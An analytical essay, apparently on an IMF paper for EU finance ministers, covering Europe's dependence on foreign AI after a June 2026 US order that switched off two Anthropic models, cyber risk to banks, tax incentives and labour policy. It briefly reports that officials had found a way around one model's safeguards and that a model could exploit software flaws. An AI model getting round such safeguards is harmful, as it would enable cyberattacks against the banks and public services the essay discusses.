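| Chance of a cut-off is 2 percent, not 5 | €12 million | No |
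| Backup saves each firm €300,000, not €600,000 | €15 million | No |
| Cut-off lasts 19 days, not a year | €1.6 million | No |

The formula also leaves out some drawbacks of government support. Ministers may back the wrong company, or spread the money so that every large country gets a data centre. If they press firms to use a weaker European model in normal times, the loss could exceed the value of the insurance. A loss of €50,000 a year per firm would come to €50 million. But a model that nobody uses in normal times will probably fall behind. The United States might also respond to European subsidies or purchasing rules with tariffs or tighter controls on chips, which would make a cut-off more likely.

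However, a good backup would reduce what a foreign government could gain by threatening to withdraw a model. This might be worth more than the money the backup would save in an actual crisis, but its value is very hard to estimate.

The IMF's recommendation reflects this uncertainty. In the Dublin paper, it says only that targeted policies "could therefore be considered", and asks governments to weigh the costs and benefits and direct support at identifiable weaknesses. Its examples are data centres, energy infrastructure and a wider range of chip suppliers. It does not propose that governments pay for a European frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given time. The Reuters story on the paper went further, reporting that Europe would need significant investment in its own AI industry.

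### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department gave no specific details of the security concern behind the order.

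Anthropic could not check the nationality of people using its models through shared cloud systems, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for everyone. The order's legal effect was to lock Europeans out, as Bertuzzi (2026) described in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, but American customers lost access too.

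Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the method narrow and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

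#### The effect on European users

Most European businesses probably lost little. Shamir (2026) pointed out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the order came only days after the models' public release. Few firms can have rebuilt their work around them in that time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. For example, a Belgian insurer that had started testing Fable 5 on Wednesday could go back to the previous model on Monday.

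Losing access was more serious for the people defending computer networks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. European governments, companies and research institutions in the programme lost that access without notice. The Next Web counts the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them, but also reports that it was still negotiating for access, so it may not have had any. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model.

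European governments had to negotiate with Washington because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The EU held talks with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

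IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that reading, arguing that this was a security problem in need of better rules and not a kill switch aimed at Europe. But it also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed, so that it covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European experts agreed the withdrawal was a warning but disagreed on how to respond.

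#### Could it happen again?

The withdrawal is good evidence that the IMF's scenario can happen and that being an ally offers little protection. It is much weaker evidence that a cut-off would be expensive, because the withdrawal was short and affected two models from one company, whereas the IMF is concerned about losing the leading foreign models altogether.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Those commitments include reporting security risks and working with the government on how Anthropic releases future models.

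Switching to another American company might not help, because the US government can restrict them all. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The company received approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that a framework the government calls voluntary now works like a licensing system. The government has not published the framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore can't tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

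### What Europe could fall back on

Mistral, a French company, is the EU's only serious contender in frontier AI, according to The Next Web. French politicians responded to the June order by calling for more support for Mistral. The company is under European jurisdiction, so an American order could not simply switch its models off. But it is only one company, and European firms that wanted the best available AI have mostly bought it from American companies.

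Open-weight models are the other main option. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This makes misuse harder to prevent, but it helps European firms that are worried about losing access. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or the developer's government forbids exports.

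The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. Most users would lose little by switching to them. A lawyer who summarises contracts with AI would barely notice the difference, but a security team racing against attackers might. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability, and a firm that switches has to retest its software and retrain its staff.

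Using a Chinese model raises different worries. Running it on European machines keeps the data in Europe, but the model could still have hidden weaknesses or political bias from training. The developer could also stop publishing new versions. Existing copies would still work but would become outdated as other models improved.

Even so, open-weight models weaken the case for subsidising a European frontier model. In the earlier example, a firm without a European alternative lost €1 million. If downloading an open-weight model cut that loss to €500,000, a European alternative that cut it to €400,000 would save only another €100,000 per firm. The expected benefit to all firms would fall from €30 million a year to €5 million, a quarter of the cost.

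#### Models need machines

Open-weight models are free, but firms need computing power to run them, and it would quickly run short if millions of Europeans switched to these models in the same week. Data centres are therefore better insurance than a European model, as long as they have enough electricity. They would also remain useful whichever model turned out to be best.

Most of the chips inside them would be American designs, so this would replace one form of dependence with another. But depending on chips is safer in one respect, because an export order can within hours disable a model that runs on an American company's servers, while chips already in Europe would keep working after a ban on sales. The shortage would build up over several years, giving governments some time to respond.

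The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that full technological sovereignty is neither achievable nor practical, and predicts that Europe will proceed in phases. It calls for alternatives for people who defend networks and for essential services such as finance, transport and energy. That seems more sensible than trying to replace every American product, because a power company that loses its security tools can put other people at risk, while an advertising agency that loses its chatbot mainly harms itself.

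### The EU's plans for its own AI capacity

EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November, eight weeks after the finance ministers met. António Costa, president of the European Council, had called the summit to discuss competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

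A steering note for the leaders described a wider dependence than the IMF's example. European users rely on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services, chips and software as well as advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). The invited speakers were Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI.

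Mistral's chief executive had also addressed a Eurogroup discussion on AI and cybersecurity in finance in July, a little over a week after Fable 5 returned, according to the Council of the EU's *Eurogroup, 9 July 2026* (2026). Mistral is an obvious guest for such meetings because it is Europe's leading AI developer, but it would also be among those to benefit most from a decision to support European AI. Ministers should therefore not treat its view of how much support is needed as independent.

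#### Seven gigafactories

The Commission's most concrete proposal is for seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres with advanced chips. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told reporters after the summit that the EU expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). She estimated that Europe's wider plans for technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion, just under 3 percent of the EU's annual output, and promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting.

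"Mobilise" usually covers public money plus the private investment that officials hope it will attract. EconoTimes noted that the leaders, in their account, did not specify how governments and investors would divide the cost. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan was not yet fully under way on the morning of the summit because governments were arguing over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The Commission had earlier promised to mobilise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, including €20 billion for gigafactories.

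By a rough calculation, the gigafactories would have to prevent almost two-thirds of the expected loss from an AI cutoff to justify their cost as insurance alone. The EU produces about €19 trillion a year. If AI raised that by 1 percent, as the IMF expects, losing all AI for a year would cost around €190 billion. With the 5 percent chance from the earlier example, the expected loss would be €9.5 billion a year. AI chips age quickly, and if the EU had to replace its €30 billion investment every five years, the gigafactories would cost €6 billion a year.

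The gigafactories probably could not do that by themselves. But unlike pure insurance, they should also earn money in normal years by renting out computing power, and protecting the benefit from AI would be worth more if that benefit were larger. The plan is therefore defensible if they find enough customers, but the chance of another American export order is unlikely to justify the cost if they stand half empty.

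#### What the leaders agreed on AI

The summit was informal, like the finance ministers' meeting, and ended without a funding decision. Costa said that the next long-term budget, especially a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, would play a decisive part. In February, Costa (2026) had promised in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* that the EU would map its dependencies and reduce them by diversifying. The Commission followed in June with a Technological Sovereignty Package to strengthen Europe's own capacity.

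French President Emmanuel Macron wanted faster decisions and said European AI companies should be able to find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium.

### Cyberattacks on shared software

The June order also showed how dependence on foreign AI can become a security problem, because European defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. The Dublin paper covers cyberattacks separately, drawing on a May blog post from the IMF, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). Fund staff members Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar wrote the post after Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

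The three, with two colleagues, set out the argument more fully in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). They are more concerned about the speed and scale of familiar attacks than about new kinds. They cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers now need an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they enter to others on the same network, 65 percent less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but its figure fits the other evidence the IMF staff present.

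Defenders cannot always match that speed. An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as they have a working program to do so, while a bank has to test a repair before installing it, because a faulty repair to a payment system could stop payments just as an attack could.

#### Why shared software makes the risk systemic

Sharing software makes it much more likely that many banks go offline at once. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of a serious cyber incident in a given month. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least five banks are hit in the same month is about one in 40 million. If the incidents instead come from a flaw in a shared program that takes all ten banks offline together, the chance is one in 100. Each bank's risk is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who looked at one bank at a time would see no difference.

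A cyberattack that takes ten banks offline at once does more damage than ten separate outages. When one bank goes offline for a day, customers can often use another card and other banks can lend it money. When ten go offline together, a company waiting for its customers' payments may be unable to pay its staff. Worried depositors may withdraw money, and banks short of cash may have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which reduces the value of similar assets at banks that were not attacked.

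Adrian and colleagues cite two recent disruptions as evidence that technical problems can spread to core markets. One was a February 2025 outage in TARGET, the system through which euro area banks pay each other, and the other was a 2023 disruption to the Bank of England's payment system. Neither was a cyberattack, and neither caused a financial crisis. The disruptions also show that the financial system can survive a short interruption.

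Firms have little incentive to pay for a backup AI, and the same problem affects cybersecurity. A bank that invests in better protection also reduces the danger to its customers and other banks, but it pays the full cost, so it will tend to spend less than would be best for the financial system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has imposed security and recovery requirements on financial firms since January 2025, partly corrects this.

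#### Reasons for doubt

According to the May blog post, the danger was still limited because few people had access to the most capable AI and because specialised banking software, whose code is secret, is harder to attack than open-source programs. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. The first weakened within weeks, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, although with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks.

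AI also helps defenders. It can scan a bank's code for flaws before release, spot unusual behaviour on a network and isolate infected machines. Defenders also benefit from being able to see their own code and repair a flaw once for everyone who uses it. Adrian and colleagues think attackers may still end up with the advantage, because good defence requires reliable data and careful management that many firms lack. This judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't give ministers a probability to plan around.

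#### What a cyber stress test does

The IMF recommends cyber stress tests without explaining them. A cyber stress test examines how quickly a bank could get its systems running again after a successful attack, while an ordinary stress test examines whether the bank has enough capital to absorb its losses in a recession.

The European Central Bank ran such a test on 109 banks in 2024. In its scenario, every preventive measure had failed and the attackers had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to explain how they would respond, keep essential services going and restore their data from backups. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test and sent supervisors to visit them.

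A cyber stress test assumes that an attacker will eventually break in, unlike a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to do so. A bank might discover, for example, that its backup connects to the same network as the original data, so one attacker could destroy both. It could then separate them, the kind of containment measure that Adrian and colleagues consider most important.

Testing banks one by one can miss systemic risks. For example, ten banks may each have a sound plan to move their work to the same cloud company, but that company might not have room for all of them at once. Adrian and colleagues say stress tests need to adapt to faster attacks that hit many firms together. The most useful next step for European ministers would be a test in which a shared supplier fails.

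### AI in trading

The Dublin paper has only one sentence on the danger that AI could amplify shocks in financial markets. In a July blog post, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) was more specific about one cause: traders' strategies could become synchronised.

When a hundred analysts read a surprising inflation figure, some will sell, some will buy and others will do nothing. But if a hundred investment funds use the same AI model to interpret the figure and its output favours selling, most of them may sell within seconds. The price then falls further than the news justifies, which can trigger automatic sales elsewhere.

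Computerized trading caused sudden market swings long before generative AI, and exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Funds could give their models different instructions and data so that the models behave less alike. Adrian asks supervisors to find out how firms use AI and which firms depend on the same systems. This is sensible because, without that information, nobody can tell whether AI has made traders more alike.

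### Debt and share prices

The Dutch Ministry of Finance warned about debt and high share prices before the meeting, but the Dublin paper contains no similar warning. The ministry cited work by the Bank for International Settlements on how funding for the AI boom has shifted from companies' own cash to debt.

That change determines who bears the losses if AI earns less than expected. Suppose a company builds a data centre for €10 billion that is later worth only €5 billion. If the company paid with its own money, its shareholders bear the whole direct loss of €5 billion. If it borrowed €6 billion, the shareholders lose their entire €4 billion and the lenders lose €1 billion. Those lenders may include banks, insurers and pension funds, which could then lend less to businesses unrelated to AI.

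Europe could suffer from such losses even though most of the investment is in the United States. European pension funds and insurers own American shares and bonds, so a fall in American markets would reduce Europeans' savings, including in countries that had gained little from AI.

The IMF knew about this danger. Georgieva said in an October 2025 speech that share prices were heading towards levels last seen during the internet boom 25 years earlier, and that a sharp fall could slow world growth. She was still ambivalent about AI at the Fund's autumn meetings a year later, according to Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026).

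Leaving out the risk of a fall in share prices was a mistake in a paper for finance ministers, particularly because the paper's own productivity estimate bears on that risk. Investors are paying for data centres and AI shares because they expect large profits. If AI raises European productivity by only 1 percent over five years, and other regions do not do much better, many of those profits may arrive late or not at all. A fall in share prices is therefore more likely if the IMF's cautious forecast is right.

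AI would survive a crash, and European firms might get cheap computing power from bankrupt data centres. Similarly, much of the cable that telephone companies laid during the internet boom remained useful after their shares collapsed. Chips lose their value much faster than cables, though, so the bargain would not last long. If a leading developer ran out of money, its European customers would need a replacement, just as they would if an export order cut off their access.

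## The remedies the IMF proposed and the evidence for them

In the Dublin paper, the IMF asked governments to correct tax distortions, use AI in their own offices, help displaced workers into new jobs and complete the single market. It had recommended versions of all four before, so this domestic advice is more familiar than its advice on foreign AI. It gave ministers very little evidence of how well any of the four measures works.

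### Taxes on software, staff and profits

A tax system can encourage a firm to replace staff even if no law mentions AI. Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, the IMF study behind the Dublin paper's tax chart, measured this incentive with the marginal effective tax rate (METR). The METR shows how much tax raises the return that an investment must earn to break even:

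*METR = (return needed before tax − return needed after tax) ÷ return needed before tax*

Suppose a firm can buy software for €100,000 that would do a part-time clerk's work. If the software loses a fifth of its value in the first year and the firm's owners want a 6 percent return after tax, it must save the firm €20,000 that year to cover the loss of value, plus enough to provide the return.

| METR on software | Return needed before tax | Saving needed in the first year |
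|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 8 percent | €28,000 |
| 0 percent | 6 percent | €26,000 |
| −20 percent | 5 percent | €25,000 |

If the clerk costs €25,500, the firm keeps the clerk under a neutral tax system. With an METR of −20 percent, it buys the software even though the software costs more. If the clerk costs €27,000, an METR of 25 percent causes the opposite mistake, and the firm keeps the clerk even though the software would be cheaper.

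The METR depends heavily on how soon a firm can deduct what it spends. If the tax rate is 30 percent and the firm can deduct the software's full €100,000 price at once, it saves €30,000 in tax. The government has in effect paid 30 percent of the price in return for 30 percent of what the software earns, so the METR is zero. If the firm must spread the deduction over many years, the METR is positive. Special credits or extra deductions can make it negative.

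#### Which countries favour software?

Brollo and colleagues found that most economies tax software and computers more heavily than buildings, though Germany and the Netherlands are among the exceptions. Only acquired intellectual property, such as patents, gets favourable treatment almost everywhere. The Dublin paper's chart shows only the ten economies whose taxes favour labour-saving assets most, so ministers could easily have concluded that the problem was general.

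For many EU countries, correcting the distortion would therefore mean taxing software less, which would speed up automation. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that high taxes on such equipment can delay the use of AI and reduce productivity growth, especially if AI displaces few workers.

Another weakness of the comparison with buildings is that raising taxes on offices would make a tax system appear to favour software more, without changing the cost of software or staff. Tax law also can't easily separate software that replaces people from software that helps them. A law firm might use the same program to dismiss two assistants or to take on more clients.

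The marginal effective tax rate (METR) matters less for firms that rent AI, as most now do. They can normally deduct a subscription in the year they pay for it, as they do with wages, so the rules for spreading deductions over several years don't affect them directly.

#### What happens to tax revenue

The more heavily labour is taxed relative to capital, the more revenue governments would lose if income shifted from labour to capital. Brollo and colleagues find that average tax rates on the two were similar in advanced economies in the early 1980s, but that by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher.

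Suppose a country taxes labour income at 40 percent and capital income at 30 percent, and AI reduces labour's share of national income from 60 to 55 percent.

| Scenario | National income | Labour's share | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €1,000 billion | 60 percent | €360 billion |
| AI adds 1 percent, shares unchanged | €1,010 billion | 60 percent | €363.6 billion |
| AI adds 1 percent, labour's share falls | €1,010 billion | 55 percent | €358.6 billion |
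| AI adds nothing, labour's share falls | €1,000 billion | 55 percent | €355 billion |

In the third scenario, the economy grows but the government collects less revenue than before. National income would have to rise by about 1.4 percent for revenue to recover. A five-point fall in labour's share of income is large, though it is close to what IMF researchers assumed in their model of the British economy.

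Brollo and colleagues recommend taxing capital income more effectively, for example through capital gains taxes, a tax on excess profits and better exchange of information between tax authorities. The Dublin paper doesn't repeat these proposals.

The obvious objection is that capital can move abroad. A country that raised its taxes when others didn't could lose some of the investment in data centres and young technology firms that Europe is trying to attract. The global minimum tax on large companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Higher taxes would probably also have only a small effect on workers' share of income. In the study's data for advanced economies, a corporate tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with a labour share only 0.1 points higher, and the statistical evidence even for that was fairly weak.

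#### Why not tax AI itself?

Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI. Officials would struggle to define what they were taxing, firms could relabel their software or run it from another country, and the tax would slow productivity growth.

The IMF's own model gives some support to taxing automation. The IMF simulated a temporary automation tax that paid for unemployment benefits and compared it with a wage tax that paid for the same benefits. The automation tax left people worse off when displaced workers could change industries fairly easily, but better off when changing industries was very difficult, because it slowed the loss of jobs. The case for taxing AI is therefore stronger if AI displaces people quickly, but the practical difficulties would remain.

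### AI in tax offices and benefit agencies

Tax offices and benefit agencies can check only a small part of what people declare. AI can help them choose whom to check by comparing each return with millions of others and ranking the most unusual. In public procurement, it can look for groups of companies that seem to take turns winning contracts.

The Dublin paper lists such uses but reports no results from them. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* also argues that AI can make public services more productive and responsive, but warns that governments must manage the risks.

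France at least has a measured result from a 2022 trial in nine departments, where the tax authority used AI to compare aerial photographs with property records. It found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which brought in about €10 million. That sum is useful but tiny for a national budget. Early versions of the software also sometimes mistook solar panels for pools.

Fraud is also harder to check than a pool, which an official can confirm by looking at the photograph. Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and its software catches 90 percent of the fraud but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the flagged claims would be honest. Flagging would still save investigators work, since fraud would be about 15 times as common among the flagged claims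 as among all claims. But an agency that treated a flag as proof would seriously harm many honest claimants.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, for example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or gross negligence in claiming childcare benefits. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Families lost their savings and homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

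From 2013, the authority used self-learning software to give applications a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the software did not show why it had selected a family.

The software was only part of the problem. Wrongful accusations began before 2013, and the authority and the courts had read the law as requiring full repayment even for minor errors. A fairer score would have spread suspicion more evenly, but the repayment demands would still have been ruinous.

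The case raises doubts about the IMF's main safeguard, which is that human judgement remains essential. The Dutch system had human reviewers, but they could not review a score properly without knowing the reasons for it, and parents had little chance of challenging it. A better safeguard would be to give officials and claimants the reasons and to measure how many accusations turn out to be wrong.

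#### Could AI repair public finances?

Two days after the AI session in Dublin, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann made a more optimistic case in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with fiscal dividend within reach* (2026). He argued that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards if Europe moved quickly to support its adoption. The "fiscal dividend" in the title is the benefit to public finances. In April he had said that reforms to the business environment, innovation and skills would ease the budgetary pressure of ageing populations and prepare countries for AI, according to the OECD's *Improving the business environment and boosting skills and employment are key* (2026).

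Growth helps by shrinking government debt relative to the economy and raising tax revenue. In a country whose debt equals its annual output, a 1 percent larger economy cuts the debt ratio by about one percentage point. With the tax rates in the earlier example, it also brings in extra revenue worth about 0.36 percent of output a year, provided labour's share doesn't fall.

Filiz Unsal, a deputy director at the OECD, told Reuters that an AI productivity surge could lower OECD countries' debt in 2036 to about 140 percent of output, from the roughly 150 percent the OECD expects, if the surge also increased employment (The News' *What AI windfall?*). Debt is now about 110 percent of output, so it would still rise by about 30 points, rather than 40.

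Estimates for the United States look better because they cover a longer period. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* calculates that an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would leave American debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after three decades. This would cut the official projection for 2056 from 175 percent of GDP to about 136 percent, still well above today's level. The article describes much of this reduction as doubtful, because the projection assumes more spending restraint than American politicians have shown.

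If AI raises private wages, European governments will also face higher costs, because teachers and nurses will expect higher pay and many pensions rise with wages. Finance ministers would take a considerable risk by spending the gains from AI before they arrive, especially since the IMF expects European productivity to gain only about 0.2 percent a year.

### Retraining and income support

The IMF wants unemployment insurance to give displaced workers time to find suitable work, and training to prepare them for it. An accounts clerk who can't cover next month's rent may take the first job on offer, even if six months of training would lead to a better one.

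Brollo and colleagues tested this idea on American areas where factories installed industrial robots between 2000 and 2007. In states with more generous unemployment benefits, the resulting fall in wages was about two-thirds smaller than elsewhere. The effect on employment was the same in both groups of states. The researchers suggest that better support let people look longer for jobs that matched their skills.

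The finding probably overstates what higher benefits would achieve in Europe. Most American states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, and many European countries already pay them for longer. Also, most workers in the study had lost routine factory jobs, whereas AI threatens office jobs more.

#### Temporary increases in benefits

In the IMF's model, raising benefits permanently helps unemployed people but discourages some from looking for work. Raising them only while unemployment is high does better. The simulated rule takes effect once unemployment is more than one percentage point above normal, and raises benefits by 0.6 percent of a person's old wage for each point of the gap. If unemployment rose from a normal 7 percent to 10 percent, someone receiving 50 percent of their old wage would get 51.8 percent. For a person who used to earn €2,000 a month, that is an extra €36 a month.

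A rule like this could miss the people AI affects first. If firms stop hiring junior programmers but national unemployment stays normal, benefits don't rise. Graduates looking for their first job often wouldn't qualify anyway, because unemployment insurance typically requires past contributions.

Brollo and colleagues also mention wage insurance. If a clerk who earned €2,500 a month took a new job at €2,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay €250 a month for a limited time. Wage insurance could help older workers, for whom a long training course may not be worthwhile, but it doesn't help people who can't find any job.

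#### Does retraining work?

Retraining usually works slowly. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes, many of them European. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year. Gains appeared two to three years after people had finished. Programmes that built skills did better over time than those that only pushed people to search harder. One reason for the delay is that people on a course have less time to apply for jobs.

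The most encouraging figures Brollo and colleagues cite come from US sector-based programmes, which train people for a particular industry such as health care or information technology. Participants earned between 14 and 38 percent more in the year after completing them. But these programmes usually select applicants carefully, so a government that offered the same courses to every displaced clerk should expect smaller gains.

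Danish evidence is closer to the problem European ministers face. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen found that, for unemployed people whose jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, teaching new skills helped more than on-the-job programmes did. Offshoring resembles AI in that the old job isn't coming back, so more experience of the same kind is of little use.

The comparison fails if the new occupation is also at risk. A Danish bookkeeper whose job moved to Poland could retrain as a programmer and expect programming to remain a good career. Today, the same choice might prove wrong within two years. Short courses for jobs that employers are trying to fill now are therefore safer than long ones based on a forecast. The EU's planned AI Skills Academy, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, will concentrate on generative AI and advanced computing, which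 may suit future specialists better than displaced clerks.

Some adjustment will happen without retraining. Brollo and colleagues cite a study that found new service jobs in Germany replaced the factory jobs lost to robots, and young people increasingly chose university over vocational training. The adjustment took years and mostly helped people who had not yet started a career.

#### The dispute over job protection

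A more contentious proposal is to make hiring and dismissals easier so that workers move to growing firms. Alfred Kammer, then head of the IMF's European department, told EU finance ministers a year before the Dublin meeting that labour market and skills reforms were the most urgent task for most countries (Kammer 2025, *National-Level Priorities to Lift Growth in the EU*). He wanted regulations that let workers go where they are most productive.

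Trade unions disagree. TUAC (2025), the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, pointed out that many countries have little AI investment whether their job protection is weak or strong. It also argued that past cuts in protection increased unemployment and held down wages.

TUAC's comparison shows that weak job protection isn't enough to attract AI investment, but it doesn't show that protection makes no difference, since countries differ in many other ways. Both sides can cite Denmark, which has the highest share of firms using AI in the EU. It combines fairly flexible dismissal rules, the least expensive part of its system for another government to copy, with strong unions and extensive support for the unemployed.

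### Completing the single market

National barriers make it expensive for a young firm to sell across Europe. Suppose a Lithuanian company sells software that checks medical invoices, and adapting it to each country's rules costs €300,000. If the company earns €1,000 per customer, it needs 300 customers in each country to cover that. It might find them in Germany but not in Slovenia, so Slovenian clinics would do without the product or buy from a large American company that can afford the cost. With a single set of rules, 300 customers across the EU would be enough.

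Financing is a second obstacle. Software companies have little to offer as security for a loan because they own mostly code, which a bank would struggle to sell if the company failed. They need investors who accept that many such companies will fail, and Europe has relatively little venture capital. Misch and colleagues therefore want to integrate Europe's capital markets and improve how assets such as software are valued in accounts. For workers, they recommend pensions that people can take across borders and easier recognition of degrees.

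#### How large are the gains?

The IMF's best-known estimates of the barriers between EU countries come from its 2024 outlook for Europe, which put them at the equivalent of a 44 percent tariff on goods and 110 percent on services. Economists measure how much less countries trade with each other than within their own borders, then calculate what tariff would have the same effect. The estimates therefore include barriers that no law can remove, such as an Italian client's preference for a lawyer who speaks Italian.

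Kammer gave ministers a different estimate, that GDP could rise by close to 6 percent over the medium term if EU countries closed half the gap between their national policies and the best available ones in their five most important areas for reform. The IMF's AI estimate of about 1 percent would correspond to a GDP gain of roughly 2 percent once firms had invested more. The estimated gain from these reforms is therefore about three times the estimated gain from AI.

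The 6 percent estimate covers national reforms but not the single market, though Kammer argued that each would strengthen the other. For example, opening a country's service industries to new domestic firms makes it more worthwhile to remove barriers to foreign ones. The estimate does not account for how likely governments are to carry out the reforms, and Kammer noted that reform activity had faded since the mid-2010s. He suggested compensating those who stand to lose, as Ireland did when it gave taxi drivers tax relief while opening their trade to competition.

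#### How far the reforms have got

Progress has been slow. In February, EU finance ministers discussed pension changes and the savings and investments union, a plan to channel more of Europeans' savings into companies (Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council, 17 February 2026* (2026)). The Commission had also proposed a market integration and supervision package that would give the EU's securities regulator direct responsibility for some large exchanges and clearing houses. Ireland and Luxembourg, which have large fund industries, have long been wary of central supervision.

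Eurogroup president Pierrakakis said in July that talks on the package were moving forward, according to Cyprus Mail's *Eurogroup chief backs digital euro rollout by 2029* (2026). He also proposed a common European auction of radio frequencies for 5G and 6G networks, with the proceeds going to technology investment. National governments now run these auctions and keep the money, so they have a reason to object.

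ECB president Lagarde told business leaders in Geneva in August that the EU had to complete the single market and integrate its capital markets to compete with the United States and China in AI (*Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU*, 2026). Her warning closely resembles the IMF's. European institutions already agree on the diagnosis, and the difficulty is persuading governments to give up powers and protected industries.

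The Commission has proposed EU Inc., a European company form that founders could choose instead of one of the 27 national forms. This would make it easier to set up a company and attract foreign investors. It would not harmonise taxes or open protected professions, so the Lithuanian company would still face many of its other costs. Unions fear that firms could use it to avoid national rules on workers' representation.

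### The argument over AI rules

The IMF wants rules that keep AI safe but leave firms a reason to innovate. Misch and colleagues warn that rigid regulation could prevent even the moderate gains they expect for Europe, though the loss they simulate depends on an assumption about how strongly rules discourage AI use.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026, and simplifying some data protection rules. Supporters argued that firms could not comply before the technical standards were ready. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, because a small company can't test its product against an unfinished standard.

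Civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the proposals as a major retreat from digital rights. Defenders of the rules can cite the Dutch scandal. The AI Act classes software that judges eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so its developers must test it, keep records and enable human oversight. Brollo and colleagues note that employers must also notify workers before introducing a high-risk system. Without such duties, a family or an employee may never learn that software contributed to a decision.

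Rules can also encourage adoption. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if an independent reviewer has checked it. Valdis Dombrovskis made a related argument in Dublin when he called for a robust framework. The Commission still presents trustworthy AI as a European advantage, though there is little evidence so far that customers will pay more for it.

The two sides disagree partly because the costs and benefits of regulation fall on different people. A start-up knows what it spends on lawyers, but nobody can count the wrongful accusations that a rule prevented. The Dutch case suggests that mistakes in public administration can be serious enough to justify strict duties there, but it is a weak argument for burdening a shop that uses AI to forecast bread sales.

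### What finance ministers have done since

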